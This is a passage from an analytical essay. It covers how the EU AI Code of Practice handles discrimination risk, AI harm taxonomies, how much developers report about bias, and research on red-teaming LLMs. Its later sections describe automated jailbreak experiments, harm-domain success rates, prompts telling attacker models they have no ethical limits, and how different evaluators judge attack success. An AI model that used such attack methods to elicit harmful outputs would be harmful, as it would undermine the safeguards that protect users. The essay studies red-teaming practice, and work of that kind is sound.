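The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, replied within a week. Its *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) begins with Recital 110, part of the Act's preamble. The recital's discussion of systemic risk includes harmful bias and discrimination, with risks to "individuals, communities or societies", as an example, so it is odd to read the Act as excluding them.

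CDT also argues that scale matters as well as capability, because under the same recital systemic risk increases with both. If employers used tools built on one model to screen ten million applicants from some group, and the model wrongly rejected an extra 2 per cent of them, 200,000 people would be harmed whether or not a weaker model would have made the same mistake. CDT objects that the drafters apply two tests, one to decide whether a model is powerful enough and another to decide whether each risk comes from that power. CDT thinks passing the first should be enough.

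Other parts of the Act support CDT's view that lawmakers cared about fundamental rights when regulating general-purpose models. Developers must report serious incidents, including breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The Commission can also write its own rules if it thinks technical standards neglect these rights. CDT finds it "perplexing" that such neglect could be grounds for rejecting a standard but not the Code.

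Finally, CDT disputes the premise that discrimination is unrelated to advanced capabilities. It cites research in which larger models understood African-American English better than smaller ones but were more prejudiced against its speakers. That research predates today's models, and a prejudice that grows with model size may not be specific to the largest ones. Still, the findings are a good reason not to assume that bias will fade as models improve.

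In a joint letter published by CDT (2025) later that March, civil-society groups added that the draft would make a poor model for technical standards. The drafters expected the Code to serve as a bridge until the EU adopts such a standard, so a risk left out of the Code could also be left out of the standard. The groups also complained that the draft departed from the consensus in the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. CDT had made the same complaint, but its examples from that report were privacy and the environment, which add little to the case for assessing discrimination. CDT was also wrong that the draft omitted environmental risks altogether, since the draft listed them for potential consideration.

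Some of the criticism came from industry. In its comments, *EU AI Act*, Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, objected to the risks that developers would have to assess, as it had since the first draft. It wanted the Code updated regularly so that developers could focus on more immediate concerns and spend less effort predicting how the technology would develop years ahead.

### Which reading fits the Act

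The drafters have the better argument on scale. Under Article 3(65), reach is one way a risk can affect the market, but the risk must still be specific to advanced capabilities. The second test that CDT objects to therefore comes from the Act. CDT's best evidence is in a recital, which in EU law can help to interpret an article but can't override it.

But a risk can be "specific" to advanced AI even if it existed before, as long as a model makes it a good deal worse. People made chemical weapons long before anybody built a language model, yet the final Code counts a weapons risk when a model significantly lowers the barriers for attackers. Discrimination could qualify in the same way. If models become good enough for employers to let them run the whole hiring process, that capability allows their bias to reach many applicants. The second draft's example of automated decisions about large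 numbers of people is a risk of this kind.

The Act therefore allows a developer to treat discrimination as a systemic risk, and probably requires it where advanced capabilities make the discrimination much worse. It doesn't clearly require every developer to assess discrimination in every model. The drafters could have kept discrimination on the compulsory list, where it was in December, and added a description that tied it to capability. They chose instead to leave the decision to each developer, who also has to pay for the testing.

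### Whether the other laws fill the gap

The drafters' list of other laws is weaker than their reading of the definition. CDT goes through them one by one:

| Law | CDT's objection |
|---|---|
| AI Act's rules on AI systems | Many products built on a risky model fall outside the high-risk category, and the rules for those inside it mostly bind the product's maker |
| GDPR | How it applies to AI models is still under discussion and depends on the case |
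| Digital Services Act | Its duty to assess risks covers only platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |
| Digital Markets Act | It covers only designated "gatekeeper" companies and contains no duties specific to fundamental rights |

The objections to the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act are convincing. A company can develop a leading model without running a large platform, and neither law was written to find out whether a chatbot treats one group worse than another. The GDPR deals mainly with personal data, so it would help more with leaks than with insults. The drafters' note doesn't name the EU's equality directives, which ban discrimination at work and elsewhere much more directly. Those directives would strengthen the drafters' case on hiring, but they act on the employer and usually after someone has lost a job.

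The Act requires the maker of a high-risk product to manage risks to fundamental rights, but only those it can reasonably reduce through the product's design or by supplying technical information. Contrary to what CDT infers, this rule can cover a bias that originates in the model, because the maker of a hiring tool, for example, can hide names from the model, have a person check rejections, or choose another model.

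But the maker has to know which models are biased before it can choose another. Under the third draft, the developer had to document its measures for detecting bias in the training data but did not have to show them to the companies building on the model. CDT argues that this puts the whole burden on those companies. The Ada Lovelace Institute compares general-purpose models to car engines, for which regulators set safety standards instead of certifying every car that uses the same engine. The comparison is imperfect, since a model's bias can depend on the product around it, but it works for faults that show up in every product.

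The clearest gap concerns ordinary chatbots. When a chatbot answers a speaker of Indian English less helpfully or more condescendingly, as Smith's team found with ChatGPT, the case may involve no high-risk system, employer or large platform. None of the four laws in the drafters' note clearly requires anyone to measure this before release.

### What developers have to test

The Code requires developers to assess the four compulsory risks before releasing a model. They must describe how each harm could come about, test the model, and estimate the harm's probability and severity. They must also define measurable risk tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. In the third draft's example for cyberattacks, the unacceptable tier was a model that could fully automate attacks on the scale of a well-resourced state, at the same cost as human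 experts or less.

Outside evaluators must test for these risks too. They need relevant expertise and enough access to the model, including, where appropriate, a version with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it searched early and in good faith but found no qualified evaluators.

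Discrimination gets this treatment only if the developer first decides that it is a systemic risk. ALLAI (2025), in an analysis of the final Code, correctly lists fundamental rights among the risks that developers have to consider, but considering them is only the first step. Under the European Commission's text, a systemic risk has the "essential" characteristic of being specific to high-impact capabilities. Whether the risk grows with a model's reach, the point that CDT pressed, is only a "contributing" characteristic. A developer can therefore list discrimination as a possible risk, conclude that it is not systemic because weaker models discriminate too, and take it no further.

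If a developer decides that discrimination is a systemic risk, outside evaluators have to test for it. The developer may use something other than risk tiers to decide how much is acceptable, which the Code does not allow for the four compulsory risks. That makes sense, because tiers are based on what a model can do, and the usual evidence of discrimination is a difference in how the model treats people. A limit on the gap in rejection rates between two groups would be more useful than a capability tier.

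The joint letter pointed out a related weakness in the third draft: outside assessors had to examine only the risks that the developer had identified. The final Code ties outside evaluations to identified risks in the same way. This works well for checking whether a developer has underestimated the danger of cyberattacks, but not for finding risks the developer has left out. The final Code does call for open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour. The third draft had gone further and asked for civil society and affected people to take part in this red teaming where appropriate. They are the testers most likely to notice bias that a developer has overlooked.

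Some bias testing may happen under other headings. The Code lists "discriminatory bias" as a possible source of systemic risk, and harmful manipulation, a risk that must be assessed, includes exploiting people because of protected characteristics such as age or religion. A tester might therefore check whether a model can be used to swindle elderly people effectively, but the Code does not clearly require anyone to check whether it gives them worse medical advice.

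Developers may also have to deal with discrimination after release, because they must report serious incidents. A developer has 15 days to report a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights once it learns that its model was involved. The deadline is ten days for a death, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and two for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers have to consider these reports when they next list their models' risks, so discrimination would be harder to leave out once someone has noticed a case and documented it well.

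Outsiders will have trouble checking how developers use their discretion. Developers send the AI Office a report on each model, but they must publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. A company that has decided discrimination is not a systemic risk can easily conclude that it doesn't need to publish its reasons.

The effect of these duties therefore depends largely on how the Commission enforces them, which it has been able to do since August 2026. The EU inquiry into incidents involving AI agents concerns security and control, so it won't show how the Commission would treat a developer that had never tested for discrimination. If the Commission adopts the enforcement priorities the chairs asked for, the narrow reading will also protect developers that never signed the Code. If it instead asks a developer to justify leaving discrimination out of its risk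 assessment, other companies will probably start measuring discrimination before they are asked.

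## What harm lists and developers' test reports contain

The drafters of the EU Code added their list of AI risks to many existing ones. Researchers, companies and governments have published dozens of harm taxonomies, which sort the possible harms of AI into categories. A harm that appears in most of them might seem worth testing for. One could also look for priorities in developers' reports on their own models, because developers have the best access to the models and decide which results to publish.

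### How the MIT repository counts risks

Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland maintain a collection of these lists called the AI Risk Repository. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, explain how they built it:

1. They searched academic databases in April 2024 for English-language documents that classify the risks of AI across several industries and places. With references and experts' suggestions, this produced 17,288 records.
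2. Two people screened titles and abstracts, using software that learned from their choices and showed them the likeliest matches first. They stopped when it no longer turned up anything relevant, after 7,945 records.
3. They accepted 43 documents. Experts kept recommending others, and by December 2025 the total was 74.
4. They copied out every category and subcategory of risk in its authors' own words, which gave 1,725 entries.
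5. A single reviewer assigned each entry to one of seven domains and, where possible, one of 24 subdomains, if it contained enough detail.

The domains come from a list of six areas of language-model risk that DeepMind researchers published in 2022. Slattery's team altered the list until it could hold everything they had collected. Many of the entries that didn't fit were about the safety and failures of AI systems, so the team added a seventh domain for them.

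An earlier paper on the repository, by Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), gives shares for every domain. The figures below come from its 2025 update, which covers 65 frameworks:

| Domain | Share of frameworks that mention it | Share of all entries |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 76% | 19% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 75% | 26% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 71% | 16% |
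| Discrimination and toxicity | 70% | 15% |
| Privacy and security | 68% | 12% |
| Human-computer interaction | 49% | 7% |
| Misinformation | 46% | 4% |

These shares have hardly changed. When the repository opened in 2024, 76 per cent of frameworks covered system safety, 73 per cent covered socioeconomic and environmental harm, and 71 per cent covered discrimination and toxicity, according to FM Magazine's *Research uncovers ‘critical’ knowledge gaps in AI governance*. In the latest version, which has 74 frameworks, more than 75 per cent cover system safety, and more than 75 per cent cover socioeconomic harm.

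The gaps between the leading domains are also tiny. Two of the 43 documents contained no distinct risks to code, and the 2024 percentages are consistent with 31, 30 and 29 of the remaining 41. System safety therefore led discrimination by about two documents, which is not evidence that the field as a whole cares more about system safety.

"System safety" also covers much more than the worries of the catastrophic-risk community. Its most common risk, mentioned in 56 per cent of the 65 frameworks, is that a system works badly or unreliably. AI that pursues goals in conflict with people's goals appears in 48 per cent, and AI with dangerous capabilities in 25 per cent. Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation, a single subdomain, appears in 63 per cent, ahead of cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm at 57 per cent. Discrimination therefore leads every subdomain of system safety, although it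 trails system safety when whole domains are compared.

The rules for inclusion may affect the result too. Slattery's team wanted broad lists, so they excluded any document about a single category of risk, such as a list of only unfair decision-making or only biological risks. But under this rule, discrimination counts as one category while catastrophe counts as several. One of the nine frameworks added in December 2025 deals only with catastrophic risks, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025). It qualified because it covers six of them, including weapons, cyberattacks, and sudden and gradual loss of control. An equally detailed list of types of discrimination would probably not have qualified.

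Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the repository doesn't record how likely or severe any risk is. Experts have since used its categories to rank the risks, but its counts don't reflect those rankings.

### What governance documents cover

CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (April 2026) reports that the MIT team and CSET applied the same categories to more than 1,000 laws, bills, standards and similar documents about AI. The documents come from AGORA, an archive that CSET runs. A language model read each one and rated how well it covered each of the 24 subdomains.

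According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the most widely covered risks include attacks on AI systems, unreliable performance, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. The least covered include the welfare of AI systems, interactions among many AI agents, and the concentration of power. Discrimination and the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks are in neither the top five nor the bottom five, so the published ranking doesn't show which gets more attention.

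Attacks on AI systems are well covered, even though only 37 per cent of the repository's 65 frameworks mention them. This may be because they are easy to legislate for. Governments can extend their existing computer security rules to AI, whereas nobody has much experience of regulating conflicts between AI agents. The MIT team similarly suggests that coverage may depend on how well a risk fits existing legal concepts.

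Most of the documents in the map are American, and many are federal proposals, so a bill that never passed can count as much as a law in force. The map also can't show whether anyone enforces the rules, which matters a lot for discrimination now that US agencies are abandoning disparate impact.

The ratings are uncertain. The language model tends to rate documents as covering a risk when they merely use governance vocabulary. "Governance failure" ranked among the five most covered risks, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative warns readers of its *AI Governance Map* to disregard this result because the model doesn't interpret the term well enough. The Initiative was still validating the method when it released the map, and it calls the patterns indicative.

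### A list for chatbots and a list for agents

NIST's 2024 guide to generative AI, which testers tried out at the CAMLIS conference, names 12 risks that such AI creates or makes worse, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024) explains. Researchers at Meta have since compiled a list for personal agents, AI systems that use services such as email and file storage on someone's behalf. Jung, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *X-AgentRed*, combined earlier work on agents into ten harmful outcomes and twelve causes. The table matches their outcomes to NIST's risks as closely as the wording allows:

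| NIST's risks of generative AI | Closest outcomes in the list for agents |
|---|---|
| Information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Physical harm |
| Confabulation, or false statements presented as fact | Misinformation and deception |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Physical harm; psychological harm |
| Data privacy | Leakage of sensitive information |
| Environmental impacts | None |
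| Harmful bias and homogenisation | None |
| Human-AI configuration, or how people work with and rely on AI | Psychological harm |
| Information integrity | Misinformation and deception |
| Information security | Unauthorised access; unauthorised actions; data loss and corruption; resource exhaustion |
| Intellectual property | None |
| Obscene or abusive content | Psychological harm |
| Value chain and component integration | None, though compromised supply chains are among the causes |

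Two outcomes for agents, economic harm and reputational damage, have no obvious equivalent in NIST's list. Weapons come first in that list because it is alphabetical, not because NIST thinks they matter most.

The Meta agent list does not include discrimination among its outcomes or causes, although it goes beyond security to include psychological and reputational harm. The omission would not be surprising in a list of security risks, such as the Top 10 for Agentic Applications from OWASP, a group that publishes security guidance. That list covers dangers such as an attacker changing an agent's goal or corrupting its memory, according to FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*.

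The omission could matter. Suppose an employer asks an agent to read 500 applications and invite 20 people to interview, and the agent marks down everyone with a foreign-sounding name. None of the ten outcomes describes this harm well, because the agent leaked nothing, broke into nothing and did roughly what the employer asked. Jung and colleagues' automated tester starts each search from an outcome on the list, so it would never search for this bias.

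NIST changed its categories between the draft and the final version. The April 2024 draft put "toxicity" in the same entry as bias, judging by the summary in BABL AI's *NIST Releases Groundbreaking Framework for Managing Risks in Generative AI*. Summaries by DLA Piper (2024) and in Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance* show that the final July version no longer mentioned toxicity under bias and grouped "hateful" content with dangerous and violent content. The MIT repository puts hate speech in the same domain as discrimination. A chatbot's insults against Muslims could therefore count as bias in one list and dangerous content in another.

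### Why counting entries doesn't measure importance

A small invented list shows how much this matters. It has four entries: discrimination, cyberattacks, weapons and privacy leaks. An author can then split or merge entries without adding or removing any harm:

| Version of the list | Entries | Share for bias | Share for security threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 25% | 50% |
| Discrimination becomes hiring, lending, policing and health care | 7 | 57% | 29% |
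| Cyberattacks become phishing, malware and break-ins; weapons become chemical, biological and nuclear | 8 | 13% | 75% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons merge into "misuse" | 3 | 33% | 33% |

Bias takes up anywhere from an eighth of the list to more than half, although the harms are the same each time. Authors usually split a category for innocent reasons, since people make finer distinctions in subjects they know well. As a result, a community's concerns get more entries when its own members write the list. This also happens in the two real lists, where NIST has one entry for information security and the researchers at Meta have about four.

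A few very detailed documents can also considerably change each risk's share of the repository's entries. The first 43 frameworks produced about 770 entries, and the nine that the team added in April 2025 produced about 600 more. Risks from interactions among AI agents make up 3 per cent of entries but come from only about three documents. Unequal performance across groups makes up 1 per cent of entries, although 17 per cent of frameworks mention it.

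The answer also depends on which subdomains count as bias or security. Unfair discrimination, misrepresentation and unequal performance make up about 7 per cent of the entries, and including toxic content raises this to 15 per cent. Attacks on AI systems, together with cyberattacks and weapons made with AI's help, make up about 12 per cent, and including fraud, disinformation and surveillance raises this to 23 per cent. Defining bias broadly and security narrowly therefore puts bias ahead by 15 per cent to 12, while the opposite definitions put security ahead by 23 per cent to 7.

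Counting frameworks is better than counting entries, because a document with a hundred entries on one subject counts only once. But merging subdomains into a domain still raises the percentage, because a framework needs to mention only one of them to be counted. System safety as a whole appears in 75 per cent of frameworks, although none of its subdomains appears in more than 56 per cent.

The frameworks are not independent opinions, because many of their authors have read the same papers. An early DeepMind paper on the harms of language models, for example, had more than 1,100 citations by the time of the repository's 2025 update. If 40 lists include a harm because their authors all read that paper, their agreement is weaker evidence than 40 separate judgements would be.

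The lists are much more useful as checklists. The average framework covers only 8 of the 24 subdomains, so a tester who relies on one list will probably overlook something. Slattery and colleagues suggest going through all 24 during a design review. Doing so would have exposed the gap in the Meta list, though it wouldn't establish how much time to spend filling it.

### How much developers report about bias

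When developers release a new model, they usually publish a report, often called a model card or system card, that describes the model and some of the tests on it. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) studied 186 of these reports and 248 sources that appeared after release, most of which were third-party evaluations.

They looked for seven subjects: bias and demeaning portrayal, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. Each report got a score for each subject:

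- 0 if it contained no evaluation
- 1 for a vague mention, such as a statement that the developer checks for bias
- 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method
- 3 for enough detail to understand the evaluation properly

Developers' own reports scored 0.77 on average, and third-party evaluations scored 2.64. The gap held for all seven subjects after Reuel and colleagues allowed for differences such as the year and the type of organisation. The odds of a higher score were roughly nine to a hundred times lower for developers' reports than for third-party evaluations, depending on the subject.

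The way the researchers found their sources probably explains much of this difference. They searched for outside papers on each subject and kept the peer-reviewed ones, so a paper on bias was in the sample because it evaluated bias. They collected developers' release reports regardless of what they covered, and gave a report a zero for each subject it skipped. The comparison is good evidence that outsiders who study bias explain their work much better than developers do. It doesn't show that outsiders have examined every model, and they concentrate on well-known American and Chinese ones.

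The 0.77 figure also seems to include material that developers published later. The quarterly figures for the 186 release reports alone work out to about 0.56 across all subjects and 0.70 for bias.

Developers' average scores on bias ranged from zero for Stability AI to 2.0 for Google. Cohere averaged 1.83, Meta 1.5, OpenAI 1.47, Anthropic 1.22 and Mistral 0.27. The companies that matter most to the government institutes and the EU Code mostly scored above the average, but even Google's reports typically gave results without much explanation of how it got them.

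The scores measure how much a developer disclosed, not the quality of the test or how well the model did, so a company could earn a 3 by describing in detail a poor test that its model failed. Some of the researchers had worked on models or evaluations in the sample. They disclosed this and scored that work the same way as the rest.

### Has reporting on bias declined?

Reuel and colleagues conclude that developers have come to report less about bias over time. Their quarterly averages since 2023 only partly support this:

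| Quarter | Models | Bias and demeaning portrayal | Unequal performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, first | 4 | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| 2023, second | 11 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 2023, third | 12 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2023, fourth | 11 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 2024, first | 18 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 2024, second | 15 | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| 2024, third | 22 | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| 2024, fourth | 19 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| 2025, first | 14 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
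| 2025, second | 22 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| 2025, third | 11 | 1.09 | 0.82 |

The bias score's average, weighted by the number of models, fell from 0.89 between January 2023 and June 2024 to 0.36 over the following year. The most recent score was 1.09, the highest since early 2023, so the drop lasted only a year.

The jump may not mean much either. Eleven reports averaging 1.09 total 12 points, which four thorough reports could produce on their own. Scores for sensitive content and privacy rose in the same quarter, so perhaps several developers that write fuller reports happened to release models that summer. It would take several more quarters to tell whether reporting has recovered.

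The large differences between developers also affect the drop. A quarter with many models from Mistral and few from Google will have a low average even if no developer changes its reporting habits. Comparing each developer's releases over time avoids this problem. Meta reported on bias in detail for its OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 models, but its most recent release contained only vague mentions. Reuel and colleagues found similar trends at Google and Anthropic. These comparisons are the best evidence that some leading developers cut back on reporting, though each covers a modest number of releases.

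Reporting on unequal performance, which is also a form of discriminatory bias, held steady and then rose. It averaged 0.69 up to June 2024, 0.68 over the next year and 0.82 in the final quarter. Developers therefore became less informative about whether their models stereotype or demean people, but not about whether their models work equally well for everyone. This may be partly because a company can report unequal performance as an ordinary measure of quality, without discussing what counts as demeaning.

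Environmental reporting declined more clearly. It averaged about 1.7 in 2022 and 0.2 in the first three quarters of 2025, and it kept falling in the quarter when bias reporting rose.

### Why companies play bias down

Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from commercial and nonprofit model developers in September 2025. One interviewee from a commercial developer said that bias gets reasonable consideration but isn't a priority, and that in the current political climate "it's something we downplay". That remark fits the pressure that the Trump administration's orders put on developers who want federal contracts.

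But politics can't easily explain why the bias score fell in the third quarter of 2024, before Trump won the November election. Political pressure might have kept the score low in early 2025, yet the score then rose while the pressure continued.

The interviews suggest other reasons. One interviewee said that bias depends heavily on context and that there are no evaluations for it. The second claim is exaggerated, since outsiders publish plenty of bias evaluations, but a test for caste bias in Hindi is little use for judging age bias in Vietnamese. Another interviewee found sensitive content easier to define and measure once the tester has chosen a cultural background.

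Companies also have a commercial reason to care more about offensive content than about bias. A screenshot of a chatbot using a racial slur is embarrassing and the problem is obvious, whereas a small difference in how a model rates two groups of job applicants is hard to show in a screenshot. One interviewee said that toxicity is already part of how companies manage risk, while bias and unequal performance are less closely tied to their reputation. Developers reported on sensitive content more consistently than on any other subject.

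The interviewee who mentioned the political climate also said that companies often run evaluations only if they help to sell the product, affect business metrics "or if regulation forces us". If other companies work the same way, developers will often skip tests for discrimination, because the EU drafters left that decision to each developer's judgement. Ten interviews can't establish how common this attitude is, and almost all the developers interviewed were probably in Europe or North America, where the researchers got most of their responses.

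"Downplay" could also mean that companies test for bias but don't publish the results. The study covers only what developers published, so it can't show whether a company stopped testing or only stopped reporting. Private testing can still lead to fixes that help users, but outsiders have no published results to check those fixes against.

### Can outsiders make up for it?

Developers may seem justified in spending their own time on security because outsiders do good work on bias. Anyone with access to a chatbot can ask it about different groups and compare the answers, but few outsiders can test whether it would help with biological weapons.

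The argument is reasonable for popular models, but it has gaps. Outside studies come after release, and peer review can take months, so companies may have built the model into their products before the findings are published. Outsiders also can't see most of the training data or change the model, so they depend on the developer to act on what they find. Because they study the best-known models, a hospital that adopts an obscure one may find that nobody, including the developer, has published a bias test of it.

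Outsiders can do very little to assess some of the other subjects, because only the developer knows how much energy it used or what it paid the people who labelled its data. Just 8 per cent of release reports mentioned those workers.

### What the reports can't show about security

The study by Reuel and colleagues can't show whether security testing has pushed bias testing out of developers' reports, because it left out security evaluations. The researchers looked at evaluations that developers had carried out with the UK's AI Security Institute and with METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that test for dangerous capabilities and behaviour. They excluded these evaluations because subjects such as biosecurity fall outside the seven categories.

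Political slant isn't one of the seven categories either, so the scores can't show whether developers replaced discrimination tests with the ideological bias tests that the US government now wants.

Checking whether security displaced bias would require scoring both in successive reports from the same developer. If Meta's section on bias shrank while its section on cyberattacks grew, that would fit displacement, although Meta might have had separate reasons for each change. If both shrank, Meta was publishing less. If security grew while bias stayed the same, Meta had found extra time for security without taking it from bias.

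Recording which results can delay a release would also help. Slattery and colleagues note that developers' plans for managing risk may cover relatively few risks, citing the plans of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The EU Code requires limits for cyberattacks and weapons, but not automatically for discrimination. A company can therefore describe its bias tests in detail and release the model whatever they found, while the only result that would stop the release might be in a shorter section on biology.

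## Experiments on how instructions and scoring shape the harms found

The number of security faults and cases of bias that a red team reports depends not only on the model but also on what the organisers told the testers to look for, and on who or what decided that an attempt had worked. A report of 40 security faults and five cases of bias therefore may not mean that security is the model's weak point. In November 2026 one group of researchers published an experiment that varied the instructions, and another published one that varied the scoring.

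### Thirteen ways to write the instructions

Feffer and colleagues began by reviewing 228 exercises and methods, 38 with human testers and 190 automated. They found thirteen ways in which the instructions differed. Four concern the text itself: how narrowly it names the harm, how long it is, whether it gives examples and whether it defines harm. The other nine describe the exercise around it:

- the testers' expertise
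- the system they attack and how they reach it
- what they may not do
- whether they also judge the replies
- how success is scored
- the format of their reports
- limits on time or attempts
- whether everyone works at once
- pay and other incentives

Two exercises that both test a chatbot for "harmful content" may have almost nothing else in common. Time limits ran from 30 minutes to two weeks, and payments from $38 for a short session to $2,000 for an expert's ten hours. Some organisers, such as Anthropic with its crowd workers in 2022, never defined what counted as harmful, while others listed categories with criteria for each. Human testers are often forbidden to take destructive actions, whereas automated attackers are often told that they have no ethical limits.

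### What 22,500 simulated attacks found

The researchers took five real sets of instructions, from Anthropic, Meta, the South Korean university KAIST, Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set as a request for a harm in one of three domains: autonomy, physical harm or psychological harm. The least detailed versions named only the domain. The next named a subdomain, such as loss of life, and the most detailed added a specific example, such as a recipe for the poison ricin.

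This produced 45 sets of instructions. An attacking model wrote 100 prompts from each set, and an automated method refined them. The researchers then used the prompts against five openly available models, making 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 remained after technical failures. Another model scored every reply from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a successful attack.

None of the three domains was discriminatory bias. "Autonomy" here means people's control over their own decisions and work, not AI acting by itself. At the two more detailed levels it meant intellectual property, and the specific example was a long passage from the novel *Snow Crash*. KAIST's original instructions were about stereotypes of people from provincial universities, and Meta's listed hate speech, but the rewriting replaced both. The experiment can therefore show that instructions affect which harms turn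 up, but not how much they would change the results of a bias test.

The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded:

| Instructions | Autonomy | Physical | Psychological | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the domain only | 19.2% | 14.6% | 20.7% | 18.3% |
| Name a subdomain | 18.9% | 13.1% | 16.0% | 16.1% |
| Add a specific example of the harm | 15.3% | 12.5% | 22.7% | 17.3% |
| Short | 16.9% | 10.9% | 24.3% | 18.0% |
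| Medium length | 15.9% | 13.3% | 15.1% | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.9% | 15.7% | 23.2% | 19.2% |
| Original included examples | 25.3% | 18.4% | 20.7% | 21.7% |
| Original had no examples | 12.9% | 10.4% | 19.1% | 14.4% |
| Original defined harm | 15.8% | 13.8% | 15.5% | 15.1% |
| Original did not define harm | 19.2% | 13.3% | 22.6% | 18.7% |

The models' apparent worst problem changes from row to row. When the original instructions included examples, attacks on autonomy succeeded most often by a clear margin, but without examples psychological harm came first by a similar margin. An organiser who ran only one version would have reported one of these rankings with no evidence of the other.

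Physical harm had the lowest success rate in every row, probably because developers guard against it most carefully. Against GLM-5.2, the largest of the five models, attacks aimed at physical harm succeeded 13.9 per cent of the time when the instructions named only the domain, and about 5 per cent when they mentioned deaths. A success rate measures how weak a model's defences are, not how serious the harm is, so a developer who set priorities from this table would work on copyright before weapons.

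### How far to trust the effects

Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to copy, while a formal definition may trigger a refusal. Bias tasks usually need a definition. The organisers at DEF CON, for example, had to explain what "less valuable" meant, whereas a tester looking for a hidden credit card number needs no definition. If definitions also lower success rates for human testers, exercises will tend to make bias look rarer than it is.

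But the evidence on examples and definitions is weak. The researchers deliberately varied the domain and the level of detail, but they left the examples and definitions as they were in the original instructions. Only Anthropic's and the UK institute's instructions had examples, and only Meta's and the UK institute's had definitions. The researchers therefore estimated each effect by comparing two sets of instructions with three others that also differed in many other ways.

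The researchers repeated the experiment with a leading commercial model writing the instructions and attacks. This time neither effect was statistically significant until they removed the part of the analysis that accounted for differences between the five original texts. They removed it because it overlaps heavily with the two properties. But without it, the analysis treats thousands of attacks derived from five texts as independent, so its tiny p-values deserve little confidence.

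The paper also concludes that the choice of harm matters nearly as much as the choice of model. A typical change of harm domain multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, and a typical change of model by 1.31. Those changes would raise a success rate of 17 per cent to roughly 20 and 21 per cent respectively. However, all five models were fairly easy to attack. When the researchers added a well-defended commercial model, the figure for a change of model rose to about 5.7 by the same calculation, making the choice of model far more important than the choice of harm. Length, the strongest predictor for the five open models, had no significant effect on the commercial model when the researchers analysed that model alone.

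No people took part in the attacks, and some of the attacking model's first attempts were harmless requests. When given instructions about copyright, it requested the first page of the US Constitution, which anyone may copy, and when given instructions about autonomy, it asked for an explanation of climate change. Human testers would rarely misunderstand a task this badly, so the exact percentages shouldn't be applied to human exercises.

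### Where definitions of harm come from

Researchers seldom decide for themselves what counts as harm. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 53 (69.7 per cent) reused an existing taxonomy, four proposed a new one and 19 used none. Only five papers (6.6 per cent) wrote their own definition of harm, and 23 gave no definition. Most of the rest borrowed a definition or let the program that scored the replies determine what counted as harm.

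Wan and Alvarado Garcia also led the interviews for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, so the two studies aren't fully independent, but the interviews help explain the counts. They interviewed 22 people who build or use red-teaming datasets, which are collections of questions meant to draw out bad answers. Ten had reused someone else's dataset, and they usually adopted its idea of harm too. One had picked a dataset because earlier papers in the same field had used it, which allowed a fair comparison. This is a good reason, but it also means a harm missing from a popular dataset can stay missing for years.

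Choosing questions from a dataset can also mean ranking harms. One interviewee had mostly selected requests for illegal advice because they considered fake news about celebrities less severe. That judgment may well be right, but readers who see only the final success rate won't know that anyone made it. Another interviewee was building a dataset about stigmas and kept those that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States.

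All 22 interviewees had a background in computer science, and none had worked with experts from other fields on red teaming. Most thought about risk to users in general, and the interviewers noticed that they often did not address the question of "risk for whom". This is a particular problem when testing for discriminatory bias, because a tester who imagines one generic user has no second group to compare with the first. The interviewees were mostly academics, 15 of them PhD students, so company teams may work differently.

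### Eight verdicts on the same answers

To see how much the scoring matters, Wan and colleagues kept the answers fixed and changed only the judge. They used 520 harmful requests from the dataset that the reviewed papers reused most. They attacked two older Meta models, Llama-2 and Llama-3, and gave the replies to eight automated evaluators taken from the literature. One evaluator simply looked for phrases such as "I cannot" and counted everything else as a success. Three were classifiers, and four were different sets of judging instructions for OpenAI's GPT-4o. For one of the two attack methods, the first author also labelled all 1,040 replies by hand:

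| Evaluator | Success rate, Llama-2 | Success rate, Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| Search for refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |
| GPT-4o, scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4o, scale, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% |

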